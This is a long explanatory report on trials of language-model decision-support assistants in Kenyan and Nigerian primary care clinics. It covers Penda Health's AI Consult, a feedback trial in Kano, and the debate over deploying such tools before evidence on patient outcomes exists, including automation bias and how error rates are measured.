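# Safety lessons from using language models in low-resource primary care clinics

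## Clinics with few doctors and the AI assistants tried in them

Since 2024, primary care clinics in Kenya, Nigeria and a few other low- and middle-income countries have tried assistants that comment on a health worker's decisions during the visit. The assistants run on language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to the text they receive, in this case a patient's record. These assistants are a form of decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians but leaves the decisions to them. The best-studied ones are built into the clinic's electronic record, the software staff use to document visits and order tests and medicines.

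Clinicians have used some form of decision support since the 1970s. Language models can comment on a wider range of problems than earlier tools, and in these clinics they advise a newer group of users, who are usually not doctors and often have no doctor to ask whether the advice is sound. Yet much of the safety argument for decision support relies on the clinician catching the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a risk wherever people use such tools, but it matters more in a clinic where nobody senior reviews the result.

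### Who treats the patients

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, or one for roughly every 3,300 people. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9 per 1,000, or one for about every 260. Both rates come from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' 2026 *Nature Medicine* report of a Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

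Other staff therefore do most of what a family doctor does elsewhere. In Kenya these are mainly clinical officers, who treat acute and chronic illness at every age after three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Most of the Kenyan evidence comes from one employer, Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi with more than 100 clinical officers and over 1,000 patient visits a day. Its clinicians regularly treat more than 300 conditions, from well-baby checks to injuries from factories and road accidents, according to *Clinical Decision Support at Penda Health*, the company's application to an MIT Solve competition for social ventures.

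Nigeria's equivalent is the community health extension worker, who has about three years of training (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*). These workers make up most of the staff in primary care facilities, and there is fewer than one for every 5,000 patients, according to *IyàwóBench* (2026), a set of test cases on fever for Nigerian clinics. Only a small proportion of Nigerian primary care patients see a medical officer, meaning a doctor, according to *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), the plan that Abaluck, Pless and colleagues wrote for a trial in the city of Kano before they began collecting data.

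Neither group can count on a second opinion. Agweyu and colleagues write that clinical officers often face complex decisions about diagnosis and treatment without access to a senior colleague. Advice by telephone draws on the same scarce people. *CHEWA* (2025), the study document for a Nigerian trial by the global health organisation PATH, notes that telephone consultations under a physician's supervision need a continuing supply of staff.

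Many patients who reach a clinic still get poor care. Agweyu and colleagues cite a figure that 60% of people in low- and middle-income countries who die of treatable conditions had already reached the health system. Kenya's Ministry of Health estimated in 2019 that only about 40% of care followed clinical guidelines. The usual errors are missing a second illness, diagnosing too late and prescribing antibiotics unnecessarily.

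Childhood diarrhoea, the leading cause of death in Kenyan children under five in 2011, is a good example because the right treatment is cheap and well known. The most effective treatments are oral rehydration salts and zinc, but in *Bridging the implementation gap*, Penda's chief medical officer, Korom, describes many clinicians as quick to prescribe antibiotics. Lack of knowledge is only part of the reason. According to Penda's application to MIT Solve, a small clinic with an unsteady flow of patients also has a strong financial incentive to test and prescribe too much. Better advice doesn't change that incentive, so a tool may improve what clinicians know while barely changing what they prescribe.

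### Reminders written as rules

Penda's first attempt at a remedy, in 2019 and 2020, was a system without AI that the company compared to a two-column spreadsheet. The first column held an input, which could be a patient's concern (a missed period) or a clinician's diagnosis (uncomplicated malaria). The second held what the guidelines recommend for that input (a pregnancy test for the missed period, the Ministry of Health's treatment for the malaria). When a clinician entered the input, the recommendation appeared in the electronic record, and the clinician had to accept or reject it before closing the visit. One click turned an accepted recommendation into a laboratory or pharmacy order, so following the guideline took less effort than ignoring it.

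Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose within 12 months from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 40% describes Kenya as a whole, not Penda before the reminders. Penda was also running other quality programmes at the same time, which may have contributed to the rise. Penda also tracks adherence by the share of recommendations that clinicians accept, and on that measure a clinician who accepts the right guideline for the wrong disease still counts as adherent.

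This last difficulty helps explain why the reminders were not enough, since a rule that starts from the diagnosis cannot check whether the diagnosis fits the patient. Adherence to particular guidelines rose, but Korom and colleagues found that a significant gap remained in how clinical officers took histories, reached diagnoses and managed patients. The rules also covered only about 90% of Penda's patients. The rest had uncommon conditions for which nobody had yet written rules. Penda had already named the continual expansion of its guidelines as a challenge in an earlier MIT Solve application, *Penda Health’s Clinical Decision Support*.

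Rule-based systems elsewhere in poorer countries have also had limited impact, which Agweyu and colleagues attribute to rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with how clinics work. Penda's version needed the patient's concern and the diagnosis in structured fields, but clinicians record most of what they learn from a patient as free text, often misspelt and full of abbreviations. A language model can work with such text directly, but its advice is harder to check. A senior clinician can read every rule in a two-column table before it goes live and knows that the same input will always produce the same advice. Nobody can read all of a language model's possible answers beforehand, so people have to check samples of its output afterwards.

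### AI Consult, first on request

After the release of ChatGPT, Korom saw that a language model might cover far more conditions and errors than the rules did, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Penda introduced its assistant, AI Consult, in February 2024. In this first version, a clinician clicked a button in the electronic record during the visit and chose to get feedback on the documentation, the patient's management or the visit as a whole. The model returned structured comments, and the clinician decided what to do. Penda's quality team audited 100 of these cases before taking the project further.

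Clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits, and the team's notes described many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, usable feedback. OpenAI attributes the limited uptake to the design, which made clinicians break off from the patient to ask for help. An assistant that works on request also depends on the clinician suspecting that something is wrong, and many errors happen because the clinician suspects nothing.

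### AI Consult in the background

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a second version of the assistant that runs automatically in every visit. Nearly all the published results concern this version.

The check follows the visit through five stages: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. Each time the clinician finishes a key field and moves to another, the electronic record sends everything entered so far to the model. Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back.

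The model receives a fixed set of instructions for the current stage, along with the patient's data. The instructions describe the setting (a clinic in Nairobi staffed by clinical officers), define what counts as a serious problem, a moderate problem or no problem, summarise relevant guidance and give worked examples of each level. The data covers age, sex, vital signs, complaint, notes, test results, diagnosis, medicines and referrals, as far as the clinician has entered them. It excludes names and other identifiers. Every check opens a new conversation, so the model has no information about the visit beyond what the record contains.

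The local guidance is specific and written in plain English in the prompt. For urinary infections, the treatment instructions list nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as suitable first choices in Kenya, and advise against starting with cotrimoxazole because it is used in managing tuberculosis. They also explain that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic as its name might suggest. The instructions for tests say not to mark a clinician down for omitting an investigation that only a larger hospital can do. Because Penda did not retrain the model, it can easily swap in another one, but the guidance is only as complete as the staff made it.

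The model then returns one colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern, and shows as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. It shows as a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. It opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can close the pop-up without changing anything. If the clinician changes the record, the check runs again and may come back yellow or green. Penda calls a visit "left in red" if the last response in any category was still red, and it uses the share of such visits to see whether clinicians act on the most serious warnings. The software also has a shadow mode, in which the model runs and the system logs its output without showing it to the clinician. These logs made it possible to count the alerts that clinicians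 without the tool would have received.

Penda chose the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, handle hard medical questions better, but Penda judged that a late answer would be useless to a clinician who had already moved on. After engineers fixed some early delays, an answer took less than three seconds on average. In the later trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient.

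This design has two limits. The model receives only the typed record, so it cannot warn about a specific sign that the clinician overlooks or does not write down. It can at most point out that an examination is missing from the notes. The colours also reflect Penda's choices. A red alert marks what the company's quality team decided was worth an interruption, as far as the model applied their instructions correctly. For instance, Penda relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history after early tests produced too many red alerts.

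### An antibiotic for a child with diarrhoea

One of the visits that Korom and colleagues reproduce in full involves the error Korom had complained of years before. A mother brought in a 17-month-old child who weighed 11.5 kg. The clinic had treated the child for vomiting the day before. The vomiting had stopped, but diarrhoea had begun that morning. The stool was watery, with mucus and no blood. The child had no fever, was breastfeeding well and showed no sign of dehydration. The laboratory found no parasites under the microscope.

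The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and entered a plan with rehydration salts, zinc for ten days and metronidazole three times a day for five days. Metronidazole is an antibiotic that also kills some intestinal parasites. The rehydration salts and zinc follow the guidelines, but nothing in the record supported the metronidazole.

When the clinician left the medicines field, AI Consult returned a red rating. Its stated reason was that metronidazole is not indicated in uncomplicated gastroenteritis without a protozoal infection and would expose the child to an antibiotic needlessly. It recommended stopping the drug, continuing with fluids and zinc, watching the child's hydration and teaching the mother which signs of dehydration should prompt her to return. The rating fits Penda's instructions, which put unnecessary medicines in the red category.

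The clinician removed the metronidazole and also changed the instructions for rehydration salts from one sachet a day to 115 ml after every loose stool. That is exactly 10 ml per kilogram, the amount in Penda's treatment instructions for a child without dehydration, although the alert mentioned no volume. Perhaps the interruption made the clinician review the whole plan, but one record is not enough to tell.

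Korom and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the tool, so it doesn't show how often the tool works this well. In a second example from the same set, a child of two and a half had been vomiting, and a blood test showed anaemia that the clinician had not listed as a diagnosis. AI Consult returned a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia. The alert did not address the recorded diagnosis of acute bacterial tonsillitis, although the child had no fever and a rapid test for streptococcus was negative. The model's diagnosis instructions include a rule to flag unlisted anaemia, explained with a very similar case, but nothing as specific about tonsillitis. An alert can be right about one problem and miss another in the same record, and a clinician who has just dealt with a red alert may well assume the rest of the record is in order.

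### A second opinion in Kano, and help by phone

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes the Nigerian trial, which tested a different arrangement at two outpatient clinics in Kano. A community health extension worker first examined the patient and drafted a complete care plan. The electronic record compiled the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan into a standard note. The worker sent this note to the model, received written feedback and could then revise the plan or leave it unchanged. The worker therefore received feedback once, on a finished draft, whereas AI Consult gives feedback several times on an unfinished one and interrupts only for serious problems.

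The trial used the September 2024 version of o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials. Sautmann and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could, "out of the box", give the kind of feedback a supervising doctor gives, because many providers in poor countries keep no records that could be used to build a tailored system. They still piloted the prompt at length, partly to stop the model from relying too heavily on laboratory tests.

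After the health worker had finished, a doctor at the clinic independently examined the same patient and made all the final treatment decisions, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial registration, *Can Feedback From a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*. Treatment therefore never depended on the model or the health worker alone. This safeguard, which an ordinary Nigerian clinic does not have, protected patients and gave the researchers a judgement of each plan from someone who had seen the patient.

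Other projects have tried to reach health workers who have no electronic records. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot that answered community health workers' questions over WhatsApp in India, with human experts supporting the model. In the Nigerian states of Kano and Oyo, extension workers can call a toll-free number and get spoken answers from a language model, without a smartphone, computer or internet connection. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* announces a trial of this service. A model on the telephone receives only the information the caller thinks to mention, so it offers less protection against mistakes than one that checks every record.

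### The main studies

The studies in the table below supply most of the evidence on what happens when health workers use these assistants with real patients. This evidence is narrower than the number of visits suggests, because the two large Kenyan studies took place in the same clinic network, Penda. The second began four days after the first ended, so many of the same clinicians probably took part in both. OpenAI paid for the first study, and its staff helped to analyse the data and write the paper. Penda employees co-wrote the second, although researchers at the Kenya Medical Research Institute–Wellcome Trust programme led it. The named models date from 2024, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that models had improved rapidly since the one Penda used.

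The first Kenyan study's published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper's table, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's summary gives the first group as 20,859, so someone most likely swapped two digits. The error is too small to affect any conclusion.

| Study | Place | Dates | Users | Assistant and model | Design | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, audit of version 1 | Penda clinics, Nairobi | 2024 | Clinical officers | AI Consult version 1, on request | Penda's quality team scored the model's feedback on randomly chosen cases | 100 |
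| Korom and colleagues, main study | 15 Penda clinics, Nairobi | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 106 clinical officers | AI Consult version 2, GPT-4o (August 2024) | Random half of clinicians in each clinic had the tool; outside physicians rated a sample of records | 39,579 (published as 39,849), of which physicians rated 5,666 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 16 Penda clinics, Nairobi and Kiambu counties | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | 103 clinical officers | AI Consult | Trial that randomised clinical officers and followed patients for 14 days | 9,691 patients enrolled |
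| Abaluck and colleagues | Two outpatient clinics, Kano | 30 January to 26 May 2025 | Community health extension workers | Feedback on a finished plan, o1-mini (September 2024) | On-site physicians examined the same patients and compared plans from before and after feedback, without knowing which was which | 500 patients planned |
| *ASHABot* | India | Published 2024 | 35 community health workers | WhatsApp chatbot with experts in the loop | Deployment study of how workers used it | None; workers sent questions |

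## Three views on using these assistants now

People who build, fund or study these assistants disagree about how much evidence a clinic needs before using one. Penda Health, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation favour using them now, with the clinician in charge. The researchers behind the Kenyan trial want evidence that patients benefit, and protections that fit local practice, before health systems expand their use. Other researchers, including a group in Lahore, doubt that a clinician's final say protects patients much, and want validation and working safeguards first. Some people have co-written papers from two of these three camps.

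### Use them now, as a safety net

The case for early use starts from the care patients already get. The World Health Organization estimates that low-quality care contributes to between 6 and 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries, and sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers. *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both figures and Bill Gates's conclusion that hiring and training cannot close the gap in the foreseeable future. If so, the fair comparison is between a health worker with an assistant and the same worker without one, because most of these patients will not see a good doctor.

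Some of the best evidence on existing care in Penda's clinics comes from researchers who are more cautious about using AI assistants to improve it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinical officer had used the first version of AI Consult, which ran only on request. The physicians found safety concerns already present in the clinicians' initial notes for 547 visits (37%). About half of these involved an unsuitable medicine, and many others involved a serious diagnosis that the clinician had not considered. In 137 visits (9% of the total), the physicians rated the potential harm as severe or life-threatening.

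Penda trains and audits its staff, so care elsewhere may well be worse. But the reviewers saw only the notes. They found concerns in 14% of high-quality notes and 63% of totally inadequate ones, and some of that difference may come from poor writing rather than poor care. Clinicians may also have asked for help mainly with harder patients.

Low standards of care also leave more room for a tool to help. In *Primary care in Kenya*, a 2022 conference abstract about Penda's earlier rule-based reminders, Korom and Kiptinness called the country's primary care "the ideal setting" for decision support. They argued that most clinicians in richer countries are specialists whose work is already good, and that it is hard for software to improve on that work without getting in their way.

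OpenAI also argues that clinics have little to gain by waiting for better models, writing in July 2025 that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor." In the company's account, the obstacles are fitting a model into a visit and persuading staff to use it, and some of that work can only happen in live use. Penda found after launch, for example, that the assistant was flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take.

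The safety argument is that the clinician makes the final decision, so a correct alert can prevent harm, while a wrong one should waste only a little time. This holds as long as clinicians recognise wrong alerts.

Gates also makes a moral argument against delay. In Rwanda in July 2026, he said that if events take their normal course, AI will benefit mainly rich countries, which he called "a great injustice", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). On this view, a health ministry that waits for more evidence also takes a less visible risk with its patients.

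### Horizon1000

The largest plan to act on this view is Horizon1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced on 21 January 2026. They committed up to $50 million in money, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That is at most $50,000 a clinic. GeekWire reports that the tools are meant to help health workers with patient intake, triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages.

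The programme starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow. Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four, and Gates wrote that the country would need 180 years to close the gap at the current pace of hiring and training. But Cullinan (2026), in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, reports that two years earlier Rwanda had set out to quadruple its health workforce in four years, and had almost done so. This is hard to reconcile with Gates's figures, since quadrupling one worker per 1,000 would reach the recommended level. Perhaps the two statements count different workers or start from different years, but the 180-year figure is a weak basis for saying that training cannot solve Rwanda's shortage.

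Other doubts are practical. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, supports using AI where no specialist is available. His organisation has used it to screen for tuberculosis in refugee camps in Chad that have no radiologists. But he warned at the same Davos meeting that many African clinics lack an internet connection and some lack electricity. Adegoke (2026) adds in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that earlier technology programmes in poor countries struggled once their initial funding ran out, and that stretched health systems may be unable to pay AI's running costs.

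Adegoke also links the timing to deep cuts in foreign aid by the United States and other Western governments. The Gates Foundation has since gone much further, committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. In September, Bishop (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said efficiency gains from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health.

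It is unclear how many clinics Horizon1000 had reached by late 2026. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed the programme first. Gates said during the same visit that Rwanda was working with his foundation and AI companies "to explore how AI can strengthen the health system", which suggests the work was still at an early stage.

Horizon1000 also goes beyond the clinician-supervised use that its backers defend as safe. Gates wants AI tools "in people's homes" as well as in clinics, and he told the Davos meeting that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor". Someone who asks one about a headache at home has no clinician to overrule it. A clinical officer saw every patient in the Penda studies, so they are poor evidence for home use.

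### Show that patients benefit before scaling up

The main researchers behind the Kenyan trial come from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Kenya, PATH and the University of Birmingham. They think the assistants have strong potential, but they don't accept better notes and plans as proof that patients are better off. In Global Washington's *AI with Accountability*, Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a senior author of the trial, asked, "Is there a benefit to the patient?"

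The trial's results were mixed, with better documentation and treatment plans but no significant difference in treatment failure. Mateen called this "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. His co-author Alastair Denniston pointed out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better clinical reasoning may change few outcomes. A health ministry with a fixed budget therefore has reason to find out what benefits such a tool would bring before buying it.

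The call for "local guardrails" comes from the same group's review of Penda's 2024 records. The model's advice agreed with Kenyan guidelines in 99% of visits. When it was inappropriate, it was often because it didn't fit local conditions, such as when it recommended a test the clinic could not do or a medicine missing from the local list. About 8% of responses contained something potentially harmful, and clinicians followed harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. Agweyu and colleagues therefore want developers to build in national treatment guidelines and train the systems on regional data. They also suggest testing narrower uses, in which the model advises only on certain conditions, shows its advice only to a supervising physician, or is used only for staff training.

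Penda has already done part of this by writing Kenyan guidance into the instructions for the second version of AI Consult. Showing the advice only to a supervising physician would be of little use in a clinic that doesn't have one.

Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, has made a similar case to a wider audience in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026). He says AI could bridge the gap between what clinicians know and what patients receive, but he worries about "premature celebration". He writes that the press and the development community treated the first Penda results as a turning point before the evidence was complete.

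Waiting for evidence on patient outcomes would mean waiting for a very large trial. Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people, Mateen told Michigan Public (2026). The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 in twelve weeks. At that pace, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, and by then the model being tested would be long out of date. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial but decided against it, partly because of the cost. They also write that nobody has settled which outcome to measure for a tool that covers almost every condition a clinic treats. Unless researchers find a more sensitive measure or a funder pays for a very large trial, "trials first" could mean an indefinite delay, which none of these researchers has asked for.

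### Doubts about the clinician's final say

Both positions so far rely on the clinician to reject bad advice. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences and nearby hospitals have tested whether doctors do. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors whose ChatGPT-4o advice contained deliberate errors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than doctors given unaltered advice.

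These doctors were free to ignore the model, and all had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to judge its output. An earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had called adequate training essential before clinics deploy these models. If this training is not enough for qualified doctors, a health worker with a three-year diploma and nobody to ask seems unlikely to do better. The Lahore group concludes that clinics need robust safeguards before widespread use. But its trial had no group working without AI, so it measured the harm from bad advice, not whether an assistant that is usually right would help overall.

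The researchers have since tested a possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of small changes to how doctors encounter the LLM's advice, so they evidently think better design might reduce automation bias.

Some obvious design changes could make over-reliance worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 83% of cases correctly with a model's help and 71% without it. When they judged that a source supported the model's advice, they adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time, up from 34%) but resisted incorrect advice far less often (35%, down from 92%). Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have been more likely to rate its source as supportive, so the citations may not account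 for the whole change. Still, adding references to help clinicians check the advice may lead them to check it less.

A broader argument comes from Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*. Their subject is autonomous triage, with little or no clinician involvement. They state that clinician-facing aids are not their concern. Even so, they cite the review of Penda's records as evidence that clinicians "did not reliably catch the failures" in a model's advice. (They call that study prospective, although it looked back at existing records.)

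Their reasoning starts with how developers train language models, first to continue text in the most probable way and then to give answers that people like. Neither stage trains a model to treat missing a rare emergency as far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, or to check for symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned. In their example, a 41-year-old woman reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't say that it peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the model doesn't check for this. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up.

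They support this with two experiments by other researchers. In a study of 1,298 members of the public, three models from 2024 identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of prepared scenarios, but in less than 34.5% when people described the problem in their own words. When researchers cut the information in 1,000 simulated headache consultations to a fifth of the full history, the share of cases in which a model identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

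This argument also applies to an assistant like AI Consult, which works from whatever somebody chose to record. The physicians who reviewed Penda's 2024 visits found the same mistake on a small scale in a response which stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, when the notes did not mention hydration. But the argument applies less strongly here because a clinical officer is in the room and can ask another question. It is strongest against the home adviser that Gates describes.

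Sivanathan and colleagues want tests that deliberately withhold information and penalise missed emergencies heavily, while also counting needless referrals. Developers would first have to show that results on simulated patients predict results on real ones, but they would not have to wait for a new kind of model. Sivanathan and colleagues say less about who should enforce this. Sands expects poorer countries to adopt AI faster, partly because they regulate it less, which anyone who wants validation first would consider a danger. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so another body would have to impose any rule requiring such tests there.

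### Shared ground and shared funders

The debate is mostly about what a clinic may do before follow-up studies of patient outcomes are complete. Nobody in it defends the present standard of care or proposes replacing clinicians. OpenAI itself called for those studies, and Penda opened its clinics to the trial.

Some of these sources also share people or funding. Three Penda employees, Korom, Kiptinness and Adan, co-wrote the review of the 2024 records and both large Kenyan studies, and Penda's human resources department recruited the physicians who judged the model's advice in the review. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and announced its $1 billion for AI less than three months after the trial was published. It also pays for a series at Semafor, which published Adegoke's report and discloses the funding. Among the critics, eight of the thirteen people who wrote the triage paper work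 at Atman Labs, an AI company, though they declare no conflict of interest.

None of this makes a result wrong, and the published trial results included a finding that was awkward for both Penda and the funder. But an independent test in another clinic network would add more than another study at Penda.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, mainly how to weigh the harm of delay against the harm of a bad tool. Much of it, though, depends on questions that evidence could settle:

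1. Do care plans improve when the judge has examined the patient, or only when the judge reads the notes? The case for early use relies heavily on notes, which an assistant can improve without improving the care.
2. Do patients recover better or avoid harm? A clear benefit would satisfy the trial researchers, while a benefit too small to detect would leave them and the supporters of early use roughly where they are.
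3. How often is the advice wrong or harmful, and how serious are the errors?
4. Do clinicians reject bad advice in real visits, where errors are much rarer than in the Lahore experiment? The safety-net argument fails if they usually don't.
5. Do they act on good advice? OpenAI believes that coaching and design can secure this, but a warning that clinicians ignore helps no one.
6. Have developers tested the tools on the diseases, guidelines and languages of the clinics that will use them, or mainly on exam questions from elsewhere?
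7. What does it take to notice when an assistant gets worse in daily use, and can an ordinary clinic afford it? Early use is easier to defend if somebody would spot the harm quickly and switch the tool off.
8. Where there are no senior clinicians, can anything else do their part of the checking?

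## Whether care plans improve, judged from records and at the bedside

Physicians who read the records of Penda's patients found fewer errors when the clinician had AI Consult. In Kano, doctors who had examined the patients themselves saw almost no improvement in health workers' plans after feedback from a language model. The two studies tested different tools with different staff, so the contrast alone doesn't show which way of judging care is better. But in the Kano study, a second group of doctors judged some of the same plans from the notes and saw a benefit that the doctors in the clinic did not.

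### Penda's records, read by 108 physicians

Penda randomly assigned 57 clinical officers to have AI Consult and 49 to work without it. Korom and colleagues excluded telephone and dental visits, routine baby checks, and visits in which clinicians document little, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines. They also excluded patients who had not consented and patients who had seen clinicians from both groups.

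The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits from the rest and sent the records to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians, whom OpenAI chose, knew that the patients came from Kenyan primary and urgent care and what resources the clinics had, but nothing about AI Consult or the study. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history and examination, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

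The main analysis covers 1 March to 18 April 2025, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. Korom and colleagues report each result as a relative fall in errors and as a number needed to treat, which here means the number of visits with the tool needed to avoid one visit with an error. The error rates in the table are calculated from these two figures. For treatment, avoiding one error in every 13.9 visits is a fall of 7.2 percentage points. Since this was a relative fall of 12.7%, the rate without the tool must have been about 57% (7.2 divided by 0.127).

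| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative fall (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 13.9 |

Korom and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and patients, and for the many visits each clinician contributed. The results for diagnosis and treatment barely changed, but the reduction in history-taking errors shrank to 25% and the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

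During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showing them how they compared with their peers in acting on red alerts. Clinicians without the tool got neither the coaching nor the comparisons, so the 13% is the effect of AI Consult and this extra support together. However, one clinician said that better notes had "a ripple effect" on staff without the tool. If habits did spread within a clinic, the comparison between the two groups understates the benefit.

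The physicians also recorded specific faults. The share of visits with an unsuitable medicine fell from 59% without the tool to 52% with it, missing advice or follow-up plans from 63% to 55%, and a probably wrong main diagnosis from 27% to 23%. Other faults were about as common in both groups: clinicians omitted a needed medicine in about 14% of visits, got a dose wrong in about 14%, and failed to escalate care in about 11%. Both groups also missed a relevant second diagnosis in 27% of visits, even though AI Consult's instructions include a rule about unlisted anaemia. The clearest gains were in fuller notes and fewer unsuitable medicines, with much less sign that clinicians were catching more of the patients who needed extra care.

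### What a 57% error rate means

By this standard, 57% of the treatment plans written without AI Consult contained an error, as did about half of those written with it. The standard is broad: a physician could give a 2 for an antibiotic that covered more bacteria than necessary and might cause minor harm, and a 1 for a serious overdose in a child, and each would count as one treatment error. Kenyan physicians who looked for safety concerns in Penda's 2024 notes found them in 37%. The 57% is therefore not a rate of dangerous care, and avoiding one error in 14 visits does not mean preventing harm to one patient in 14.

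*AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary by UCSF CODEX, a University of California team that works on better diagnosis, warns that the unusually high baseline and the non-standard measure of errors may have inflated the reported reductions. The baseline matters most for the absolute gain. If a clinic started with treatment errors in 20% of visits, the same relative reduction would lower the rate by only 2.5 percentage points, and it would take about 39 visits to avoid one error. Clinics with better care, or researchers with a stricter definition of error, should not expect Penda's figure of 14 visits.

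Korom and colleagues' projection for the whole company also looks too high. They estimate that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. But that total seems to include over-the-counter requests and other visits that the study excluded, since Penda recorded about 88,000 visits of all kinds during the 79 days of the study, or about 400,000 a year. About 62% of visits at the 15 clinics were eligible for the study. If the tool helps only in visits of that kind, the estimate falls to about 18,000.

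### Physicians who often disagreed

Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by a statistic called kappa, ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Roughly half of treatment plans contained errors, so two raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time. Primary care notes often leave room for more than one reasonable judgement, and the physicians had already trained for the task and received worked examples of each score, so better instructions may not help much.

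This disagreement doesn't by itself make the benefit doubtful, because random mistakes by raters who don't know which group a patient was in tend to hide an effect rather than create one. Suppose each plan either does or doesn't contain an error, and each physician judges this correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two such physicians would agree in 62.5% of cases, close to what happened. They would also pass some bad plans and fail some good ones in both groups, which would halve any real difference between the groups. A measured fall of 7 points would then reflect a true fall of about 14.

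The calculation fails if the raters share a bias. If most of them give a plan a higher score when the notes are fuller, and AI Consult leads clinicians to write fuller notes, the raters will find a benefit whether or not patients got better care. Adding raters wouldn't remove this bias, and even perfect agreement among them wouldn't rule it out.

### Kano plans, judged by a doctor who saw the patient

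Abaluck and colleagues designed their trial partly to avoid this problem. They argue that a retrospective review mainly tests whether a record is internally consistent, and that a reviewer cannot account for something the clinician missed or chose not to write down. So they asked the on-site physician, who had treated the same patient, to judge the health worker's plans.

The trial involved 21 health workers, eight physicians and 660 patients. Many of the patients were harder cases than such health workers usually manage alone, and the health workers said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician outside the study.

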